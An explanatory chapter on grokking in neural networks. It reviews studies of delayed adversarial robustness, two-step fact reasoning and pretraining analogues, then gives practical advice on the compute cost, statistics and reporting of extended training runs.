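The network in the forgotten run at OpenAI improved late, but it was tiny, and its task had an exact rule and a table small enough to check in full. Most training runs have none of these features, so the episode is useful as advice only if networks also improve late on other tasks. Researchers have looked for late gains in image recognition, reasoning over facts and the pretraining of language models, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text.

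### Image networks that become harder to fool

Image networks usually do well on unseen pictures early in training, so Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, looked for late gains on a harder test. They used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. After each training update, they altered the test images in 10 small steps (100 for handwritten digits), each in the direction that raised the network's loss. No pixel value could move by more than a set limit between 0.03 and 0.20, which is 3% to 20% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

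They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on the altered images began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly equaled its accuracy on ordinary test images after about 200,000, a pattern they called delayed robustness. Liu and colleagues had enlarged the starting weights to make image networks grok, but this experiment did not. The same late gain appeared in a small network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, in image networks trained on two other collections, and in a 12-layer language model that predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text. For the language model, they altered the lists of numbers that represent the characters rather than the text itself, so nobody could carry out this attack by typing.

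Humayun and colleagues explain the late gain through the points where ReLU neurons switch on or off. Between these points, the network's output changes linearly. They counted how many neurons switch within a small neighborhood of an image. The count fell at first, rose while the network fitted its data, and then fell again as the switching points moved away from the images and gathered near the borders between classes. With few switching points nearby, a small change to an image has a steady, predictable effect. The second fall always came before the late gain, but the researchers could not explain why the fall starts so late.

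The "always" in the title "Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why" is too strong. With batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network using the current batch and is common in image networks, robustness did not appear or came much later, so the main experiments left it out. Weight decay also had a different effect than in arithmetic, and raising it from 0 to 1 delayed robustness on handwritten digits. Larger batches, larger networks and more correctly labelled data all made robustness appear earlier.

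A network that resists one method of attack can still fail against another. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) repeats the test with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, and again finds that robustness appears late. The models were a handwritten-digit network, a language model trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M, a language model with about 160 million weights. Pythia was tested only against tiny changes, of at most 0.001.

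Networks closer to everyday use can become more robust after test accuracy levels off, so a researcher who stopped at that point would have missed the gain. Longer training may not be the only way to get it. *GrokAlign* (2025) reports that constraining, during training, how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input can produce robustness and speed up grokking.

### Questions that need two facts

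The closest match to the arithmetic runs comes from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 20 facts about each of 2,000 invented entities. The network also had to answer two-step questions without writing down the step in between. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, it should give 1964 as the birth year of Barack's wife.

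The researchers trained the network on all the individual facts and a random share of the two-step answers. After about 14,000 training steps it scored over 99% on its training data, but its best accuracy so far on unseen two-step questions was 9.2%, compared with 0.05% for guessing. That accuracy kept improving with more training and came close to 100% after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many.

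The wait depended on the ratio of two-step answers to single facts in the training set. At a ratio of 7.2 it was long, but at 18 the network reached 96.7% on unseen questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Changing the number of entities while holding the ratio fixed made no difference, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the data matters rather than its size. The ratio can also be read as the fraction of possible questions included in training. They built the training questions from 95% of the facts, and each of those 38,000 facts leads on to about 19 others, which makes about 722,000 possible questions. A ratio of 7.2 covers about 38% of them and a ratio of 18 about 95%. As with the addition table, the delay disappears when the training set includes nearly all the possible examples.

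Longer training did not help with the other 5% of the facts. The network had seen these 2,000 only as single facts, never inside a two-step question, and after 2 million steps it still got none of the two-step questions about them right. The researchers traced the failure to where the network stores facts. Its lower layers look up the first fact and its upper layers the second, and it stores a fact in the upper layers only if some training question uses it as a second step. Nothing in training rewarded storing the other facts there, so more steps could not help. On another task, comparing two entities by an attribute such as age, the network looked up both facts in the same layers and did learn to answer questions about the reserved facts, though again only after long training.

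He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether waiting for grokking is worthwhile. They used a transformer that reuses the same weights in every layer, so a fact stored once is available at both reasoning steps. This network learned to answer questions about the reserved facts, which 2 million steps of training without this change had not achieved. It fitted its training data at about 100,000 steps, took another 200,000 to learn to find the linking entity (Michelle, in the example), and leveled off after 1 million.

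Then they added training questions that used each reserved fact in both positions. The network arrived at the same method within 300,000 steps and absorbed new facts just as well afterwards. He and colleagues see a trade-off between data and computing time. Long training may be necessary when two-step examples are scarce, but with enough of them a researcher can stop when the training score stops improving.

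Researchers also produced what they call fake grokking. When they added questions that used the reserved facts only as second steps, the learning curve looked like grokking, but the network did not work through the linking entity. After further training on 2,000 new facts, it had memorized them but could not combine them with old ones. Networks that did work through the linking entity could immediately use a new fact as a first step, but not as a second. A late jump in the test score therefore doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the intended rule.

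In an example from Wang and colleagues, a transformer trained long enough to grok scored 99.3% on a harder comparison task, where each answer required finding two linking entities among thousands of facts. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the facts in their prompts, scored between 11.3% and 37.3%, and guessing would give 33.3%. Those were leading models in 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. The small transformer also had the advantage of long training on these particular facts.

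### Language-model pretraining

A language model usually goes through its pretraining text about once, so unlike the models in the arithmetic runs, it has no fixed set of examples to fit perfectly and then keep revisiting. Researchers who look for grokking in pretraining have to redefine it.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied 10 saved versions of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. They counted a piece of training text as memorized once the model's loss on it had fallen below a small threshold and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each version to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and science questions. Scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized a good deal of text. This happened at different times for different groups of text and questions, which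 the researchers call local grokking, rather than in one late jump for the whole model.

The study by Li and colleagues differs greatly from the 2022 experiments. They acknowledge that a model can reach a low loss on text it has not yet seen, which earlier work might have counted as generalization. They also sorted the test questions by the step after which the model always answered them correctly, so each group's score had to rise at about that step, whatever the cause. The saved versions of the model were roughly 120,000 steps apart, too far to measure a lag precisely.

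Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the gains came from pretraining, and that the 2025 definition has no validation set. They built a closer equivalent of grokking from grammar tests, which check whether a model assigns a higher probability to "Paula references Robert" than to "Paula reference Robert". An example counted as exposed if the decisive phrase, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference", appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

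Researchers trained models of 35 million, 60 million and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps on web text. On five kinds of grammar test, the 60-million model reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on the exposed examples than on the unexposed ones. To see whether chance could explain this lag, they split the examples at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same, and the random splits did not reproduce it. They had started with 67 tests. They excluded most of the others because the model learned them too early or too late to measure, and one because it showed no lag.

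The lag seems real, but random splits can't rule out every other cause. Phrases that turn up in web text probably contain more common words, which would make those examples easier regardless of exposure. The researchers also counted a phrase as exposed if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if that was after the model had begun to answer correctly. Muckatira and colleagues contrast their short lag with the prolonged gap in earlier work.

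| Study | What came late | How late | Match with the 2022 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Answers to unseen two-step questions | Training data fitted at 14,000 steps, near-perfect at about 700,000 | Close |
| He and colleagues | Two-step answers about reserved facts | Training data fitted at 100,000 steps, stable after 1 million | Close |
| Humayun and colleagues | Resistance to altered inputs | From 10,000 steps to about 200,000 in ResNet18 | Partial, since test accuracy rose early |
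| Li and colleagues | Benchmark scores, group by group | Differs between groups | Mostly the word |
| Muckatira and colleagues | Grammar in phrases the model had not met | 100 to 900 steps | Mostly the word |

The two close matches trained networks from scratch on invented facts, so they are larger versions of the arithmetic tables. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to see standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed, and none of the later work on pretraining overturns that. Neither pretraining study gives a reason to extend a language model's run. The grammar lags occurred within the first 2,000 steps, before anyone would stop training, and extending a run that makes a single pass through the data means adding new text or repeating the old.

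### "Cannot learn" and "not yet"

The best argument for longer runs is that a failed run doesn't rule out later generalization. A researcher who stops at 100,000 steps and sees chance-level accuracy has learned only that the network did not generalize in that time, but in a table of results this easily becomes "does not learn". MIT Technology Review quotes Hattie Zhou, who co-wrote the paper on predicting grokking from early learning curves: "Can we ever be confident that models have stopped learning?"

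Even Power and colleagues, who discovered grokking, concluded too much from a run with a limited budget. They carefully reported that x³ + xy² + y had not generalized within the budget, but then described the networks as "converged" and as having found no real patterns.

Later work shows that such verdicts depend on the setup. In the 2022 experiments, networks could learn x² + xy + y² if they had enough of the table. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) lists the same operation, modulo 97, as one that did not grok in runs of up to 200,000 steps. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) also reports no grokking after 50,000 epochs on half the table. Since the operation is learnable, each failure reflects a particular combination of network, settings, data and training time.

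AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave general advice to keep training in April 2019, two years before the OpenAI team presented its finding. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, he wrote that people are tempted to stop when validation loss seems to level off, but that networks keep improving for an unintuitively long time. He once accidentally left a model training over the winter break and found in January that it was state of the art, meaning it matched or beat the best published results.

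Karpathy's model was presumably already good and improved with extra training, while OpenAI's had been useless on unseen equations. His advice to "leave it training" also comes at the end of his recipe, after the researcher has found the best design and settings. An earlier step recommends early stopping, which would have ended the arithmetic runs before the model generalized.

### Runs that nobody reports

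Both stories come from people whose forgotten runs succeeded. Someone who returns from vacation to find a network still at chance level stops the run and has nothing to publish. The public record would look the same if labs had forgotten a thousand runs and two had succeeded. Nobody has published a count, so the two anecdotes can't show how often a forgotten run succeeds.

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how often grokking occurs, though only for tasks that researchers knew had a rule. Four of the six operations in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* grokked within 200,000 steps, and eight of the 12 in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* did so within 50,000 epochs. Even under these favorable conditions, a third of the operations did not grok within the training limits. On an ordinary problem, the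 researcher does not know whether the data contain an exact rule.

Some networks may never generalize, however long they train. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* compares pairs of formulas that differ by one small term. Networks trained on half the table for (4x + y²)³ modulo 97 answered every unseen case correctly, but with xy added to the formula, they got only 2.27% of the unseen cases right. Training accuracy was 100% for both, so a researcher could not have used it to decide which run to continue. A third formula, (5x³ + 2y⁴)² − y, reached 72.32% on unseen cases with a modulus of 97 but 2.64% with a modulus of 23, where guessing would get about 4% right.

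The other objection is that training longer often takes more compute than the alternatives. Researchers can shorten the delay by changing the weight decay, the scale of the starting weights or the way they encode the inputs, and Liu and colleagues could remove it entirely on arithmetic. More data also helps. At the rate the OpenAI team measured on the S5 table, training ten times as long makes up for only six or seven percentage points of data, or about 800 to 1,000 equations out of 14,400. When more examples are easy to get, it makes little sense to train longer instead.

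A long wait can still be worthwhile if no more examples are available, or if the researcher wants to study the delay itself. Researchers should also do a long run with good settings before claiming that a type of network can't learn something.

### What waiting costs

The million-step division run took about 1,000 times as long to generalize as to fit its training data. If fitting takes one hour, a run 10 times as long takes 10 hours, one 100 times as long takes about four days, and one 1,000 times as long takes about 42 days. A researcher with one processor can do the first two fairly often, but can justify the 42-day run only with a specific reason to try it.

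If a researcher extends a share f of a project's runs to k times their planned length, the project's total compute rises by a fraction f × (k − 1). With 20 one-hour runs, extending one to 10 hours raises the total from 20 hours to 29, an increase of 45%.

| Share of runs extended | To 10 times the planned length | To 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | +9% | +99% |
| 1 in 20 | +45% | +495% |
| 1 in 5 | +180% | +1,980% |
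| All | +900% | +9,900% |

Extending a few runs in stages is feasible, but extending all of them is not. Out of 400 runs, a researcher might extend 20 to 10 times their original length, then only the most promising one to 100 times. The first stage adds the equivalent of 180 original runs and the second adds 90, increasing the total amount of training by 67.5%.

Nine extra hours on a stalled run would be enough time for nine new one-hour runs with different weight decay, more data or another network. If runs are extended to 10 times their planned length and one in ten then succeeds, each late success takes an average of 90 extra run-lengths. Runs by He and colleagues often needed more than a million steps, so the team could not search widely for the kinds of data that cause fake grokking.

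Extending a training run past its planned endpoint costs little more than electricity when the processor would otherwise sit idle over a weekend or holiday. Researchers can then deliberately do the kind of long run that revealed grokking by accident at OpenAI, as long as the extra runs have low priority and yield the machine as soon as someone needs it.

None of this carries over to the largest models. A training run that occupies a cluster for three months would take two and a half years at 10 times its length. Humayun and colleagues, whose results favor longer training, warn about the carbon emissions from training large models this way.

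### Stopping when the result looks good

Statisticians distrust running an experiment until it works, because each look at the results is another chance to get a good one by luck. If a single check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one. Someone who extends a training run, keeps testing it and stops at the first good score seems to be running an experiment until it works.

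The jump in accuracy in the arithmetic runs is far too large to be luck. Random guessing would get about 48 of some 4,700 held-out equations right, give or take about seven. The chance of guessing 100 or more correctly is below one in 10 billion on a single test, and below one in 10,000 even over a million tests. The networks that grokked got nearly all 4,700 right.

This calculation only rules out luck. If a bug lets held-out equations into the training set, the score will jump no matter how many equations there are, so the team's second, independent implementation matters more than any significance test.

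Checking accuracy repeatedly is misleading when the gain is small. If a network's accuracy on test images fluctuates by half a percentage point, the best of 50 checkpoints will look better than the last one even if nothing has improved. Small test sets, such as the ten held-out sums in some early maps of grokking, have the same weakness. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the validation set to choose when to stop and a third set, left untouched until the run is over, to measure the score they report.

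Extending runs can also spoil comparisons. If a researcher tests a new method against an old one, finds both at chance, and extends only the runs with the new method, any later success may be due entirely to the extra training. All the runs need the same longer training, including any control run on shuffled answers, where there is no pattern to learn.

A stopping rule written down in advance avoids much of this trouble. The runs in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* ended when test accuracy had exceeded 98% at three consecutive evaluations, or at 200,000 steps. Requiring three evaluations guards against a single lucky reading. The paper dates grokking from the first step at which test accuracy reached 90%, and no operation that failed passed 78%, so the choice of threshold did not affect which runs counted as successes. Unlike conventional early stopping,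 the stopping rule does not end a run for lack of progress. It would, however, miss a network that generalizes and later loses the ability.

### Which runs to extend

The run most worth extending is one with perfect training accuracy and chance-level validation accuracy, when a similar run with more data has already succeeded. The successful runs also help estimate how long to wait. If networks took 5,000 steps to generalize with 40% of the data and 15,000 with 35%, a stalled run with 30% is worth continuing to at least 45,000 steps, and probably further, because the delay grows by a larger factor with each cut in data.

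Other stalled runs need a bug fixed before they are trained longer. Karpathy warns that training "fails silently", since a program with a mistake often runs without an error message and just learns badly. One of his tests, which takes minutes, is to train the network on as few as two examples and confirm that the loss approaches its lowest possible value.

The learning rate is also worth checking before extending a run. Many researchers lower it on a schedule that brings it near zero at the planned endpoint, so extra steps change almost nothing. Karpathy notes that a schedule copied from another project can lower the rate too early, and he keeps it constant until the final tuning. Power and colleagues also kept it constant, although lowering it had worked better in some situations. If they had used a falling schedule, the run that a coworker forgot to stop would probably not have shown grokking.

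| What the researcher sees at the planned end | What to try |
|---|---|
| Perfect training score, validation at chance, a similar run with more data succeeded | Extend to 10 times the length |
| The same, but no similar run has ever succeeded | Try stronger weight decay and more data, then extend one run |
| Training score still low | Look for a fault or change the settings, since the network has not fitted its data |
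| Training loss exactly zero | Use more precise arithmetic or a different loss, because rounding may have stopped learning |
| Learning rate near zero | Restart from an earlier saved version with a constant rate |
| The validation questions need something that training never rewards | Change the data or the network |
| Validation accuracy good and level | Extend only the best model, and test robustness too if it matters |

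Signals computed inside the network can help rank stalled runs, but most require a known solution or give poor estimates of when the network will generalize, so they are currently less useful for deciding whether to abandon a run.

### Budgets, saved copies and reports

The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing can be anywhere from nothing to 1,000 times the fitting time, so it makes sense to space training budgets by factors of ten. Extending a run from 100,000 steps to 120,000 tests very little, while going to a million covers as much of a logarithmic scale as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Three or four such budgets span the whole range of delays seen in the arithmetic experiments, and at each one the researcher decides again whether to continue to the next.

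Researchers have to test the network throughout the run, at intervals that grow as training continues. Testing 20 times for each tenfold increase in steps takes only 80 tests between step 100 and step 1,000,000. Without these tests, a researcher who finds a good network at the end can't tell whether it generalized early or late, and can't stop the run soon after it succeeds.

Saving copies of the network during training makes a run easy to extend, because it can continue from where it stopped. For a network the size of OpenAI's, with about 400,000 weights outside the symbol embeddings, a copy takes about 1.6 megabytes, or about 5 with the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight. Eighty of the larger copies fit in 400 megabytes. The researcher should also save the split between training and held-out examples, so that a restart does not change it. Saved copies also let researchers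 examine the flat stretch later, as Nanda and colleagues did with theirs.

Both a late success and a failure in a single run need repeating with new random seeds. Three failures out of three are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 63%. Seven failures out of seven lower that limit to 35%. Three successes out of three are compatible with a rate as low as 37%. Power and colleagues used three seeds in most experiments, so their results are stronger evidence of what networks can learn than of what they can't.

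A run that reaches its training limit without grokking gives a lower bound on the time needed, and the report should present it that way, with the limit, the data fraction, the number of seeds and the final validation accuracy. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* does most of this in one sentence, reporting that four operations do not grok with its setup at 50,000 epochs and half the data, so anyone able to train for longer knows where to start.
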